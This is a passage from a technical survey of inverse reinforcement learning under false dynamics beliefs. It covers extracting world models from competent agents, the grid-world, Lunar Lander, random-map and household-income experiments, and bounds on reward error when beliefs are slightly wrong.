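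The stakes shouldn't be too high or too low, because higher stakes make the person's belief matter more to their choice but also make the choice more predictable. In a one-step task where doubling the stakes doubles the log-odds of choosing the better action, the estimate of the belief is most precise when those log-odds are about 2.4, or a 92% chance of choosing that action.

Errors in the estimated frequency of the reference action can be worse, because when that action is staying put, the researcher finds a state's value by dividing by 1 − γ. If the person stays put in half of 400 decisions, the error in log π is 0.05, and the resulting error in the state's value is 0.5 with γ = 0.9 and 5 with γ = 0.99. Rawat and Rust note that methods that plug raw choice frequencies into the model are less precise than methods that solve the model for each trial set of parameters. Repeatedly replacing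 the raw frequencies with the fitted model's predictions can recover the lost precision in large samples.

The task counts also apply to each state separately. Forty-eight anchor tasks may identify the unrestricted belief about a square if the person visits it in all 48, but not if they visit it in only ten. People avoid places they think are dangerous, so the researcher may have the least data where a mistaken belief has the largest effect. The researcher can start some tasks in those places, or assume that the buttons work there as they do elsewhere.

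### Recovering a world model from a capable agent

Another line of research assumes that the agent is competent instead of assuming a formula for its choices. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. The paper also gives an algorithm that extracts the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. The researcher sets the goals and so knows them. The agent must choose deterministically and succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is called the failure rate, but it doesn't have to be soft-optimal.

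To find the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, the algorithm gives the agent an either-or goal. The agent must try a in s several times, returning to s after each attempt. With its first action, it must commit to one of two goals, either that s′ follows at most r times or that it follows more than r times. As r rises, the first goal becomes easier, and a perfect agent switches to it once its probability of success passes one half.

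With ten attempts and a true probability of 0.3, the agent switches at r = 3. That alone tells the researcher that the probability is between 0.26 and 0.355. More attempts narrow the range. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

where P is the true probability and n is the goal depth, the number of sub-goals the agent must be able to reach in order. For P = 0.3, a depth of 100 and a failure rate of 10%, the estimate is within 0.07. Even an agent with a 90% failure rate reveals P to within about 0.02 if it can handle goals of depth 10,000.

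A simplified algorithm was tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee, but the average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

These either-or goals can distinguish Ana from Ben without a reference action. The tasks discussed earlier can't tell them apart, because the two behave alike whenever the reward depends only on the state and the action. An either-or goal rewards a particular outcome of a particular action. Suppose both are asked to wait ten times in room 1 and can choose between "at most two waits lead to room 2" and "more than two do". Ana, who thinks waiting never moves her, chooses the first, while Ben, who thinks it moves him half the time, chooses the second.

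A perfect agent answers each question only yes or no, so finding the switching point among 100 attempts takes up to seven questions. An unrestricted belief about 49 squares and four buttons has 9,408 free probabilities, which at seven questions each comes to nearly 66,000 questions. A soft-optimal person needs only 48 tasks because choice frequencies show both the size and the direction of a difference in value, although measuring those frequencies takes many decisions per task.

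The same contrast explains another theorem by Richens and colleagues, about agents that are competent only at goals they must reach on the next step. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices put no useful limit on any transition probability. If all actions had the same effect, any behaviour would be optimal for one-step goals, and that effect could be almost anything. A soft-optimal person reveals more, because if they earn 1 for reaching s′ on the next step and the task then ends, their log-odds of choosing one action over another equal the difference between the two actions' believed chances of reaching s′.

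### Simpler goals and partial knowledge

The either-or goals of Richens and colleagues can be stated briefly, but each combines a huge number of possible sequences of outcomes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses goals with only two acceptable sequences. For example, the agent chooses between getting s′ once and missing it m times in a row. If the true probability of s′ is 0.3, the agent prefers three misses to one success, but one success to four misses. These two choices show that the probability is between 0.28 and 0.32.

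For agents with a failure rate below one half, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n instead of 1/√n. This is faster only for agents that sometimes fail, because Richens and colleagues' error for a perfect agent already shrinks like 1/n. Cifuentes also extends the original approach to agents that choose partly at random. Their failure rate must also be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two options could have a failure rate of one half without revealing anything.

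Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that demanding competence everywhere is unrealistic. They prove that no imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal can keep its failure rate below a fixed level on goals of every depth. They therefore test one transition at a time, asking the agent to choose between reaching s′ exactly r times and exactly r + 1 times in n attempts. The two outcomes are equally likely when the transition probability P is (r + 1)/(n + 1), so each choice places the agent's estimate of P above or below that value.

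If the results are consistent with the true probability, the algorithm certifies the transition, and the error is at most

1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

In the example with P = 0.3, a depth of 100 and a failure rate of 10%, this gives 0.03 instead of 0.07. But the second term doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper, so beyond a depth of about 630, Richens and colleagues' bound is tighter.

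Lu and colleagues also tried the method in a maze with 625 states. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at uncertified ones, it often went in circles.

### When the agent is competent only by its own belief

A person with a false belief about the dynamics may fail these competence tests badly. Suppose a button works 30% of the time and the person thinks it works 70% of the time. Offered a choice between "at most five successes in ten" and "more than five", the person chooses "more than five" and expects to succeed 85% of the time. They actually succeed 5% of the time, while the other option would have succeeded 95% of the time.

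Richens and colleagues show that their algorithm still works if the agent is competent according to its own model of the world. The proof is the same, but the algorithm returns that model, B, instead of the true dynamics P. In the example, the person switches options at r = 7, and the researcher correctly concludes that the person believes the probability is near 0.7. This version needs the shared-belief assumption because the person's choices for all the goals must make sense under a single model.

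It also removes an important check, because a researcher can measure real competence by counting successes but can't observe how often the person would have succeeded in the world they imagine. Some inconsistencies would still show up, such as a person switching back and forth as r rises.

Lu and colleagues' certification method doesn't fill the gap. It needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide which transitions to certify, so it should reject transitions that the person is badly mistaken about. Those are the ones a researcher studying false beliefs most wants to know about. Lu and colleagues make no claims about rejected transitions, because poor performance could come from bad planning as well as from a wrong model.

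They also prove that if an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false world model in which the same behaviour counts as competent. That model may have nothing to do with what the agent believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) likewise holds that behaviour only partly identifies an agent's world model. To read the person's 70% as a belief, the researcher has to assume that the person plans sensibly.

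## Experiments with simulated and real people

Researchers have tested these methods mostly on simulated people, because they can program a false belief into a simulation and check whether the method finds it. The methods do find it when the rewards are known and the belief has a simple form. There is much less evidence from real people. The main human experiment used known rewards and showed that the fitted belief was useful for helping players, but not that the players held it.

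### Unscrambling a simulated person's buttons

Reddy and colleagues began with their grid world of 49 squares. Any square can be the target, which gives 49 tasks. The person gets a large bonus for reaching the target, a large penalty for leaving the grid and a smaller reward for moving closer. All 49 tasks are anchor tasks.

The experiments simulated two people who are wrong about what the four direction buttons do in a grid. One mixes up the buttons in the same way on every square, while the other mixes them up differently in different places. For the second person, the "left" button might move them down in the top half of the grid and right in the bottom half. Both choose actions that would be nearly optimal if the buttons worked as they believe.

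Reddy and colleagues recorded 1,000 demonstrations per task, fitted one belief to between 1 and 49 tasks, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. They checked how often the fitted belief predicted the next square the simulated person expected. Accuracy rose with the number of tasks and was higher for the person with the same mix-up everywhere. The action-intent prior, which assumes the person only confuses the effects of real actions, could also help with that person, but its effect was mixed for the person whose mix-up varied.

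Reddy and colleagues don't explain why a consistent mix-up is easier to learn, and the reason isn't obvious. Rearranging the buttons on a square doesn't change which neighbouring squares the person thinks they can reach, so both people give every square the same long-run value. With complete data, each square should be equally easy to decode for either person. Perhaps the recordings covered the grid less evenly for one of them, or the program used the same rearrangement on every square.

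These simulated beliefs are also unusually easy to identify. A person who is certain what each button does assigns only probabilities of 0 and 1, so many of the other beliefs that would fit the same choices require probabilities below 0 or above 1, which are impossible.

In another simulation, the person steers a dot to a target with four arrow keys. The keys control the dot's acceleration, so it keeps drifting after each press. The simulated person thinks the keys control its speed directly, with no inertia, and therefore circles the target or leaves the screen. Reddy and colleagues recovered this belief from 49 tasks with 1,000 demonstrations each. They had given the model only eight adjustable coefficients, and one setting of them matched the programmed belief exactly, which might not be true of a real person's mistaken belief.

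Simulated people also never learn, because the program never updates their belief about what the buttons do. An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Reddy and colleagues asked why someone who knew what the buttons really do would keep a different belief. A real person who kept moving the wrong way would probably notice.

### Using the fitted belief to infer rewards

The next simulation used the person with the same mix-up everywhere to test whether the fitted belief helps infer unknown rewards. Reddy and colleagues first fitted the belief, then used it to infer a reward for each square in other tasks. They scored the inferred rewards by calculating how much true reward an agent would collect by pursuing them, and averaged the scores over ten random tasks with ten seeds each.

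The inferred rewards were accurate with the fitted belief, but a standard method, which assumed the person understood the buttons, failed. Reddy and colleagues also tried a version of Herman and colleagues' joint method, which did better than random guessing but much worse than the two-stage method. Another reviewer had asked for a comparison of this kind, arguing that it was unfair to test only against a method that assumes the person's belief is correct.

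The two-stage method also had more information than the joint method. It learned the person's beliefs about the buttons from tasks with known rewards, while the joint method had to infer the rewards as well. The gap therefore doesn't show that fitting in two stages is a better algorithm.

The same reviewer asked what happens when the person's belief is only slightly wrong. The published experiments don't test this, since all the simulated people are badly mistaken. So they don't show how wrong a belief has to be before collecting anchor tasks and fitting the belief is worth the effort.

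Wei and colleagues also tested joint estimation, but on simulated robots. Robots trained with it performed better than those trained with earlier methods, though that doesn't show that the method can recover a person's mistaken belief.

### Twelve people playing Lunar Lander

Reddy and colleagues' human experiment involved 12 participants, nine men and three women, with an average age of 24. After 9 to 18 practice attempts, each person played 45 times without help and 45 times with it. The researchers varied which condition came first so that practice would not favour either one. Each person's unassisted games provided five demonstrations for each of the nine landing sites.

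The belief that best fitted these games was that Lunar Lander runs more slowly than it does. The assistant used this belief to translate each button press into the action whose real effect came closest to what the player expected.

Players landed far more often and crashed far less with the assistant (F(1,11) = 109.58 for successes and F(1,11) = 126.33 for crashes). With 12 people and two conditions, these values mean that the average improvement was about three times the standard deviation of the improvements across players, so almost everyone probably benefited. Players' average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" also rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

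Reddy and colleagues say these results give them confidence in the fitted belief, but better landings are weak evidence for it. The assistant reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and players went from 18 actions a minute to 84. A slower craft that responds more gently is probably easier to land whatever the player believes. The study only compared playing with the assistant to playing without it. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could have also tested an assistant that slowed the craft without using the fitted belief.

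The fitted belief explained the players' button presses better than the real physics did. But someone who understands the game perfectly and reacts slowly may also press buttons at times that would suit a slower game. Reddy and colleagues also mention that people may know the real dynamics but find them too hard to plan with, and so use a simplified version.

Uncertain perception can also look like a false belief. Neupärtl, Tatai and Rothkopf (2020), in *Intuitive physical reasoning about objects' masses transfers to a visuomotor decision task*, note that people's judgements about moving objects often differ from Newtonian physics. They cite research that attributes at least some of these errors to people combining uncertain observations with reasonable prior expectations, not to any misconception about physics. A lander player who can't see exactly how fast the craft is falling might make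 similar errors.

The "known" rewards may also cause errors. Reddy and colleagues assumed that players were pursuing the game's own reward function, which penalises speed and tilt as well as crashes. Suppose a player wants to land but doesn't mind coming in fast. The reward is fixed, so the program can only fit the fast descent by adjusting the player's inferred belief. A belief that the game is slower than it is would fit, because the player would then expect the same presses to produce less speed.

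For each participant, Reddy and colleagues built the assistant's model by fitting one belief to the unassisted games of everyone who had played before. After the participant finished, they fitted a belief to that person's own games and confirmed that it was the same. This makes the fitted belief look like a common human misjudgement, but slow reactions are also common and could explain the match.

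Another reviewer suggested adding a task with a different objective, such as hovering, but the published study doesn't include one. If a belief fitted to landings had helped researchers infer that a player wanted to hover, the case for it would be much stronger. The assistant infers where players want to go next, but nobody has used the players' fitted belief to infer a reward that the researchers didn't already know.

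### Thousands of maps with unknown rewards

Shah and colleagues ran the largest test with unknown rewards. They generated 8,000 random 14-by-14 grid maps, each with walls and seven squares that carried a positive or negative reward. The person could move in four directions or stay put, and a move sometimes slipped sideways. For each map, the program received the person's whole policy instead of a few recorded walks. It fitted one neural-network planner to all the maps and a separate state-only reward to each.

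They simulated twelve people: an optimal planner, five people with different flaws, and a noisy version of each. Only two of the flaws are false beliefs about the dynamics. The overconfident person overestimates the chance of the most likely outcome, so they walk too close to dangerous squares. The underconfident person underestimates it and takes long detours. Of the other three flawed people, one is short-sighted, one gives in to nearby temptations, and one foresees a temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it.

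As in Reddy and colleagues' test, the score is the true reward collected by an agent that pursues the inferred reward, here as a percentage of the maximum. Averaged over all twelve people, the joint method scored 86.4% when its planner started out nearly optimal and 2.6% when it started at random. Shah and colleagues compared it with training the same network on simulated optimal or soft-optimal people and leaving the planner fixed. These fixed assumptions scored 67.0% and 79.7%. The scores for the people with false beliefs were:

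| Simulated person | Assumed optimal | Assumed soft-optimal | Planner learned from anchor tasks | Joint method, no known rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| Underconfident | 88.0% | 74.7% | 86.7% | 88.5% |
| Noisy overconfident | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% |
| Noisy underconfident | 86.7% | 91.3% | 91.2% | 92.4% |

For the noisy overconfident person, the joint method beats the soft-optimal assumption by 2.2 points, but the difference could easily be chance, since the reported uncertainties are 1.3 points for the joint method and 2.3 for the assumption. For each person in the table, the joint method does about as well as the better of the two fixed assumptions. This is useful to a researcher who doesn't know how noisy the person is, but it isn't evidence that the planner learned the false belief. The 7.0%, for example, is mostly due to noise,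 since assuming optimality also scores only 8.5% for a noisy person with correct beliefs.

The false beliefs did very little damage. Shah and colleagues also replaced the neural network with an almost exact planner that assumed correct beliefs. For people who acted without noise, it scored 98.1% when the person's beliefs were correct, 97.5% when the person was overconfident and 98.9% when they were underconfident. Ignoring the mistake therefore lowered the score by less than one point, while planning with a neural network lowered it by about ten. They conclude similarly that, for all the biases they tested, the learned planner's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning the bias.

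An inferred reward can also score well while being wrong about every square except the best one because, as Shah and colleagues point out, an agent can do nearly perfectly if it identifies the best square, walks there and stays. This test would therefore miss many of the errors that arise when a method mistakes a person's weak trust in the controls for a weak preference.

The method that used anchor tasks did worse than the joint method for all four people with false beliefs, even though it had 7,000 maps with known rewards. Shah and colleagues think this is because it did not start from a nearly optimal planner. That starting point suits overconfident and underconfident people, who are close to optimal. It would be badly wrong for people with reversed or scrambled controls, but the experiments include no such people.

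The version with a random start predicted people's actions better than any other. On new maps with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 68.0% of the noisy overconfident person's actions, compared with 61.6% for the version that started near optimal. But the rewards it inferred were almost useless. A model can therefore predict behaviour well, even in new situations, and still be wrong about what the person wants. Likewise, in Lunar Lander, a belief that explains the button presses better isn't guaranteed to be the right one.

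### A possible labelling error

The joint method's small advantage for the noisy overconfident person depends on whether Shah and colleagues labelled their results correctly. They tested two ways of training from a nearly optimal start, one that updates the planner and the rewards together and one that alternates between them. According to the text, the main algorithm updates them together and scores 86.2% for an optimal person. In the results table, however, 86.2% is the score for alternating, and updating together scores 88.5%.

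If the two columns are the wrong way round, the main algorithm's score for the noisy overconfident person falls from 86.3% to 81.4%, which is below the 84.1% achieved by assuming the person is soft-optimal. Its average over all twelve people falls only from 86.4% to 85.0%.

Other remarks in the paper conflict on whether the printed column labels are right. Shah and colleagues write that learning beats both fixed assumptions for some people, such as the one who gives in to temptation and the one who plans around it, especially in their noisy versions. For the noisy person who gives in, the alternating column fits this claim (82.5% against 77.3%), but the joint column (75.8%) does not. But they also write that joint updating works better than alternating, which agrees with the printed labels. The mistake may be a single wrong number in the text. Until someone reruns the experiment, the 86.3%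 is weak support for learning a false belief from tasks with unknown rewards.

### Household income and women's work

An and colleagues use changes over time instead of many tasks to separate beliefs from rewards. They first tested their method on simulated people who choose between two actions for six periods. The reward for one action is always zero, and the reward for the other is −2, 0.4 or 2.1, depending on the state. With 2,500 people whose beliefs were false, the method estimated these rewards as −2.00, 0.40 and 2.13. Assuming that people's beliefs were correct gave estimates of −2.53, 0.24 and 2.56, and a larger sample did not reduce the error.

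The estimated beliefs were much less precise. With 2,500 people, the estimate of one believed probability had a standard deviation of 0.39 over 1,000 repetitions, compared with 0.29 for numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The true beliefs listed with these results don't match those described in the text, so it is hard to tell how far off the estimates were on average. Quite different beliefs evidently led to similar choices and similar rewards. This may not matter to a researcher who only needs the rewards, but these estimates would be of little use for learning what people believe.

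In a second simulation, with no final period, allowing for false beliefs sometimes made the reward estimates less accurate. The simulated people misjudged some probabilities by 10 to 15 percentage points. With 2,500 people, one reward parameter whose true value was 0.20 was estimated at 0.22 on average (standard deviation 0.02) when beliefs were assumed correct, and at 0.19 (standard deviation 0.06) when beliefs were estimated too. Assuming correct beliefs usually gave the closer estimate because the bias it caused was smaller than the extra noise from estimating the beliefs.

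An and colleagues then applied the method to the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American families. They used yearly records of 1,767 women aged 39 to 60 to study how each household decides whether the wife works. They classed household income as low (up to $17,000), medium (up to $150,000) or high. They assumed that all households share the same belief about how income changes, and that high-income households with a working wife predict their income correctly.

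The estimated beliefs differ greatly from what happened. When the wife doesn't work, medium-income households appear to expect a 55.6% chance of staying in the same band next year, but 92.1% did. (The paper's text attributes these figures to households where the wife works, but the results table lists them under not working.) High-income households appear to expect a 45.0% chance of falling straight to the low band if the wife doesn't work, but only 0.7% did.

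Households earning more than $150,000 are unlikely to have thought they had nearly an even chance of earning less than $17,000 a year later. The inferred beliefs may instead reflect changes in reward that the model leaves out. The model assumes that the reward for working depends on income but not on age between 39 and 60, and that everyone stops making the decision at 60. If women work less as they age because of their health or because they become eligible for a pension, the model can't represent this as a change in reward. It can only account for the change through the approaching final period and what households expect before then.

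The reported standard error of the 55.6% figure, 0.064, also looks too small, since the corresponding estimate in the simulation with 2,500 people had a standard deviation of 0.31. The women's records are longer, about 13 years on average instead of six, but this probably doesn't explain a fivefold difference.

An and colleagues calculated how the women would behave if they kept the same preferences but held correct beliefs. At age 55, the share who work would rise from 45.9% to 47.5% among low-income women and from 63.0% to 64.6% among medium-income women, but fall from 65.0% to 61.2% among high-income women. An and colleagues suggest that telling low-income women how incomes really change might encourage some of them to work. But these changes are small for such a large correction in beliefs. If replacing a 55.6% chance with a 92.1% chance barely affects what people do, their behavior is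 weak evidence of which one they believe.

The inferred preferences depend on the beliefs too. With estimated beliefs, working appears most rewarding for women in medium-income households, but with correct beliefs, it does for those with high incomes. The standard errors for the high-income group are too large to be sure of the order.

### What human studies have not yet tried

Other studies of real subjects also relied on known rewards or a short list of possible beliefs. Reddy and colleagues describe work by Golub and colleagues (2013), who knew the reward and estimated an internal model from rhesus monkeys' control of a brain-machine interface. Rafferty and colleagues inferred students' misunderstandings in educational games by choosing among a fixed set of candidate beliefs.

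A brief search found no human studies from 2025 or 2026 that fit one dynamics belief across several tasks with unknown rewards. The closest recent example is the tennis study by Anderson and colleagues, who treated the reward as known.

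## Errors in inferred rewards when beliefs differ slightly between tasks

The simulated people in these experiments held exactly the same belief in every task. A real person might think a button works 5% of the time in one task and 4% in the next, and a researcher who fits one belief to both will get at least one reward slightly wrong. Whether that difference matters depends on how much the person prefers some outcomes to others, which rewards the researcher allows, and where someone later uses the inferred reward.

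### The error in one task

Let B_k be the belief the person plans with in task k, and B the single belief the researcher fits. Suppose the researcher has the right soft value function V_k. They will have it if, for one action in every state, they know both the reward and what the person expects to happen. For any other action, the inferred reward then exceeds the true one by the amount found earlier for a wrongly assumed belief:

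γ Σ_s′ [B_k(s′ | s, a) − B(s′ | s, a)] V_k(s′)

Both beliefs add up to one, so a constant added to every value makes no difference. If the beliefs disagree about where one percentage point of probability goes, the error is 0.01γ times the difference in value between the two destinations. The size of the error is therefore at most

γ × (total variation distance between B_k and B) × (range of V_k)

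The total variation distance is the share of probability that has to move to turn one belief into the other. The range is the highest value minus the lowest.

The range of V_k can be as large as the range of the rewards divided by 1 − γ. If beliefs differ by one percentage point of probability, the error in the inferred reward can therefore be as much as 9% of the range of the true rewards when γ = 0.9, and 99% when γ = 0.99.

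Values spread this far apart only when the person expects good and bad states to last. If one landing pad pays 1 per step forever and another pays nothing, their values differ by 10 with γ = 0.9 and by 100 with γ = 0.99. Ana, from the two-room example, can return to the better room if she keeps pressing "go", so raising her γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the difference between her rooms only from 6.9 to 16.8.

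### Five per cent or four

Ana can wait, which she thinks keeps her where she is, or press "go" to try to move to the other room. Her log-odds of pressing "go" are 0.31 in room 1 and −0.31 in room 2. With a state-only reward and γ = 0.9, these choices imply that room 2 is worth 1.00 more per step than room 1 if she thinks "go" works 5% of the time, and 1.17 more if she thinks it works 4% of the time. If she believes 4% in this task, a researcher who assumes the 5% fitted to her other tasks will therefore infer a difference of 1.00 instead of 1.17.

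The error formula gives another way to calculate the effect of the same mistake. Under the 4% belief, the rooms differ in value by 8.6. If the researcher has these values right but assumes 5%, the inferred reward for pressing "go" is 0.9 × 0.01 × 8.6 = 0.078 too low in room 1 and 0.078 too high in room 2. A state-only reward can't include an error that applies to only one action, so the researcher has to change the values instead. The difference in value falls to 6.9, which lowers the difference in reward from 1.17 to 1.00.

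These two inferred rewards differ only by reward shaping under the 5% belief, so they make the same predictions about someone who holds it, but they can perform differently when the true dynamics don't match that belief. If an assistant uses the action-dependent reward in a building where "go" always works, most of the error is equivalent to shaping, and the rest is equivalent to undervaluing room 2 by 0.009 per step. If "go" really works 5% of the time, the remaining error is 0.17 per step, because the assistant incurs the false penalty for pressing "go" about twenty times before reaching room 2 instead of once. The state-only reward undervalues room 2 by 0.17 per step in both buildings.

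Shaping can't account for every error, because it has only one free number per state, while the error has one for each action in each state. In Reddy and colleagues' grid world, shaping has 49 numbers and the error has 196.

A longer horizon doesn't always increase the error in the inferred reward. With γ = 0.99, a researcher who assumes that the reward depends only on the state and confuses 4% with 5% would infer a reward of 1.00 when the true reward is 1.04. The longer horizon increases the error in the value difference, but a state-only reward depends on that difference multiplied by 1 − γ. Long horizons are a bigger problem when the inferred reward can also depend on the action.

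### Where the fitted belief lands

When the person's belief varies between anchor tasks, the fitted B is a compromise between those beliefs. With plenty of data, it minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the person's choice probabilities and the model's, summed over all recorded decisions. KL divergence measures how badly the model's probabilities predict the person's choices, and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree.

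For small differences, the compromise is roughly a weighted average. Take the lander player who believes that firing the side engine reaches the left pad with probability b and the right pad otherwise. The weight of task k is approximately

N_k q_k (1 − q_k) (γD_k)²

where N_k is the number of recorded decisions, q_k is the share in which the player fires, and D_k is the difference in value between the pads. The weight grows with the square of what is at stake, so one important task can outweigh many minor ones.

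Suppose there are ten anchor tasks with equal data, and waiting is about as good as firing in each. The pads differ in value by 2 in nine tasks and by 6 in the tenth, so the tenth task has as much weight as the other nine together. If the player believes b = 70% in the nine and 60% in the tenth, the fitted belief is 65%, which the player did not believe in any task.

The researcher next infers a reward in a new task, where the player again believes 70% and the left pad is worth 4 more than the right. The tenth anchor task makes the inferred reward for firing 0.9 × 0.05 × 4 = 0.18 too high. Without that anchor task, there would be no error.

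This error is hard to detect from the model's fit. The model predicts that the player fires half the time in all ten anchor tasks, while the player fires 52% of the time in nine of them and 43% in the tenth.

An unusual task with an unknown, unrestricted reward does less harm, because it doesn't influence B and only its own inferred reward is wrong. Restricting the unknown rewards can help identify B from those tasks, but it also allows an unusual task to distort B for all the others.

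### When the errors cancel

A difference between B_k and B causes no error in the inferred reward if it only changes how probability is divided between two pads that the player values equally.

Other errors cancel on average across tasks. Suppose room 2 is worth exactly 1 more than room 1 in two tasks, and Ana thinks "go" works 4% of the time in one and 6% in the other. A researcher who assumes 5% in both will infer differences of 0.85 and 1.13, which average 0.99. That average is good enough for estimating what she usually wants, but an assistant helping with one of the tasks would still use a reward difference that is about 14% off.

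Errors don't cancel when the belief changes along with the reward. Suppose the lander player is a little optimistic about reaching whichever pad is worth more. The player thinks firing reaches the left pad 75% of the time when the left pad is worth 4 and the right 0, and 65% of the time when the values are swapped. The fitted belief is about 70%, and the inferred reward for firing is 0.18 too high in both tasks.

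This error is hard to spot because the player appears to like firing the engine equally in both tasks, as a player with a real preference would. If the player's belief were constant and the researcher had it wrong, the apparent preference would reverse when the pads were swapped.

### From a wrong reward to a bad decision

An inferred reward can be wrong and still predict the person's choices in the same task, as long as the researcher keeps using it with the belief B it was fitted with. That is enough for imitation, which doesn't require knowing the demonstrator's real preferences, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. But an assistant that acts on the person's behalf needs to know those preferences, and it should plan with the true dynamics P.

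Suppose every inferred reward is within e of the true one, after allowing for shaping under P. The assistant then misjudges the total discounted reward of any plan by at most e/(1 − γ), so the plan it chooses falls short of the best one by at most 2e/(1 − γ). Combining this with the earlier bound on e gives a maximum loss of

2γ/(1 − γ)² × (total variation distance) × (range of the rewards)

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the person's planning, because a small difference in belief affects how much future reward they expect. The other comes from the assistant's planning, because the assistant can repeat an action whose inferred reward is slightly too high.

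For example, the false reward for firing is about 0.2 when γ = 0.99. Suppose an autopilot uses this reward in a version of the game where firing can keep the craft in the air. Hovering forever would appear to be worth about 20, while landing on the better pad is worth 4, so the autopilot would never land. With γ = 0.9, hovering forever would appear to be worth only 1.8, so the autopilot would prefer a safe landing on the better pad.

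### A bound that holds when choices reveal the reward

The calculations so far concern particular beliefs and tasks. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask more generally whether a nearly correct model of a person guarantees a nearly correct reward. They describe the reward by parameters θ and prove one reassuring result and one pessimistic one.

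The reassuring result has two conditions. There must be a single best-fitting θ, and the logarithm of each choice probability must be strongly concave in θ. This means that the log-likelihood curves downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c, as θ changes. The expected squared error in θ is then at most

(2/c) × (average KL divergence between the person's policy and the model's)

where both policies use the true reward and the average is over the states the person visits.

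With unlimited data, the fitted reward predicts the person's choices at least as well as the true reward would under the same wrong model. The KL divergence measures how badly the true reward predicts those choices, so it limits how much better the fitted reward can predict them. Because the log-likelihood is curved, a reward far from the fitted one would predict much worse, so the true reward must be close to the fitted one.

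Suppose Ana thinks "go" works 4% of the time, the true difference in reward is 1, and the researcher assumes 5%. The KL divergence is 0.00026, and c is about 0.0235 for rewards in this region. The bound on the error is therefore 0.15, almost exactly the error the researcher makes.

Hong and colleagues also give a version in terms of the person's belief. They show that the KL divergence is at most

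2|A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest possible reward in absolute size. Δ is the largest sum of absolute differences between the two sets of transition probabilities, or twice the total variation distance. For Ana this gives 8 instead of 0.00026, and the final bound allows an error of 26 in a reward difference of 1. It shows that the error must vanish as the beliefs converge, but it is far too loose to tell a researcher whether one percentage point matters.

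The two conditions also exclude the hardest cases. If two rewards lead to the same choices, there is no single best fit and c is zero. If they lead to nearly the same choices, c is tiny and the bound is huge. Hong and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem, but a researcher inferring rewards for many tasks usually faces both problems at once. Hong and colleagues also describe a small grid that violates the concavity condition: as one reward parameter increases, "up" goes from being the best action to a worse one, then becomes the best again.

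Their experiments support the reassuring result, since the error in the inferred reward rose gradually with the error in the belief. But each had only one number to infer. In the grid worlds, it was the value of the goal, and the simulated people underestimated how often they would slip. In Lunar Lander, it was the position of the pad, and the simulated people misjudged the power of the engines.

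Hong and colleagues also trained a policy to imitate ten people, who often crashed before moving far enough sideways because they didn't allow properly for gravity. As the researchers' model came closer to this policy, the error in the inferred pad position shrank. However, because the pad's position was the only unknown, few different rewards could explain the same choices in these experiments.

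Assuming the wrong type of model can cause much larger errors in the inferred reward than getting a parameter slightly wrong. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used random decision problems and a simulated car to compare a method given the simulated person's type of irrationality with one that always assumed noisy rationality. Using the wrong model hurt inference far more than the irrationality itself did. If a researcher treats impatience as a false belief, results about small differences in belief don't limit the error in the inferred reward.

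### Results that rule out a guarantee

Hong and colleagues prove that, for any task with continuous actions and any finite set of recorded choices, there could be a person whose choice probabilities are arbitrarily close to the model's in every state and for every reward, but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two possible values of θ.

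Hong and colleagues construct this person by adding narrow spikes of probability to the researcher's model at exactly the recorded actions, but only when the person has one particular reward. The spikes are so narrow that they hardly affect the KL divergence. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. A small change in someone's belief about an engine would normally alter their choices between all similar throttle settings, not just the recorded ones.

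A more serious problem remains even with plenty of data. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that a method that assumes the wrong transition probabilities can't guarantee that the reward it infers has exactly the same optimal policies as the true reward. They thought nearly correct probabilities would probably still lead to similar policies.

A follow-up paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), shows that no method can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the person's true one, however close the assumed transition probabilities are to the ones the person plans with. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they are almost unrelated. The theorem covers almost all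 standard models of choice, including the soft-optimal one.

The proof uses rewards that depend on the outcome of an action. Suppose pressing "go" in room 1 gives a reward of 95M if it works and −5M if it doesn't, where M is a positive number. Someone who thinks it works 5% of the time expects an average reward of zero, whatever M is. Someone who thinks it works 4% of the time expects an average of −M per press. A researcher who assumes 5% can add this term to the inferred reward without changing the fit, and the true reward could also contain a term that averages zero under the person's own belief. If the two beliefs are closer together, a larger M produces an equally large error.

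Forbidding rewards that depend on the outcome doesn't solve the problem, because shaping can have the same effect. Suppose the researcher assumes 5%, adds 1,000 to the value of room 2, and adjusts the reward so that the fit stays perfect under that belief. Under the 4% belief, the adjustment acts like a penalty of 0.9 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 9 for pressing "go" in room 1 and a bonus of 9 for pressing it in room 2. This is much larger than the real difference between the rooms. The simple error formula excludes this case by assuming that the researcher has the right values.

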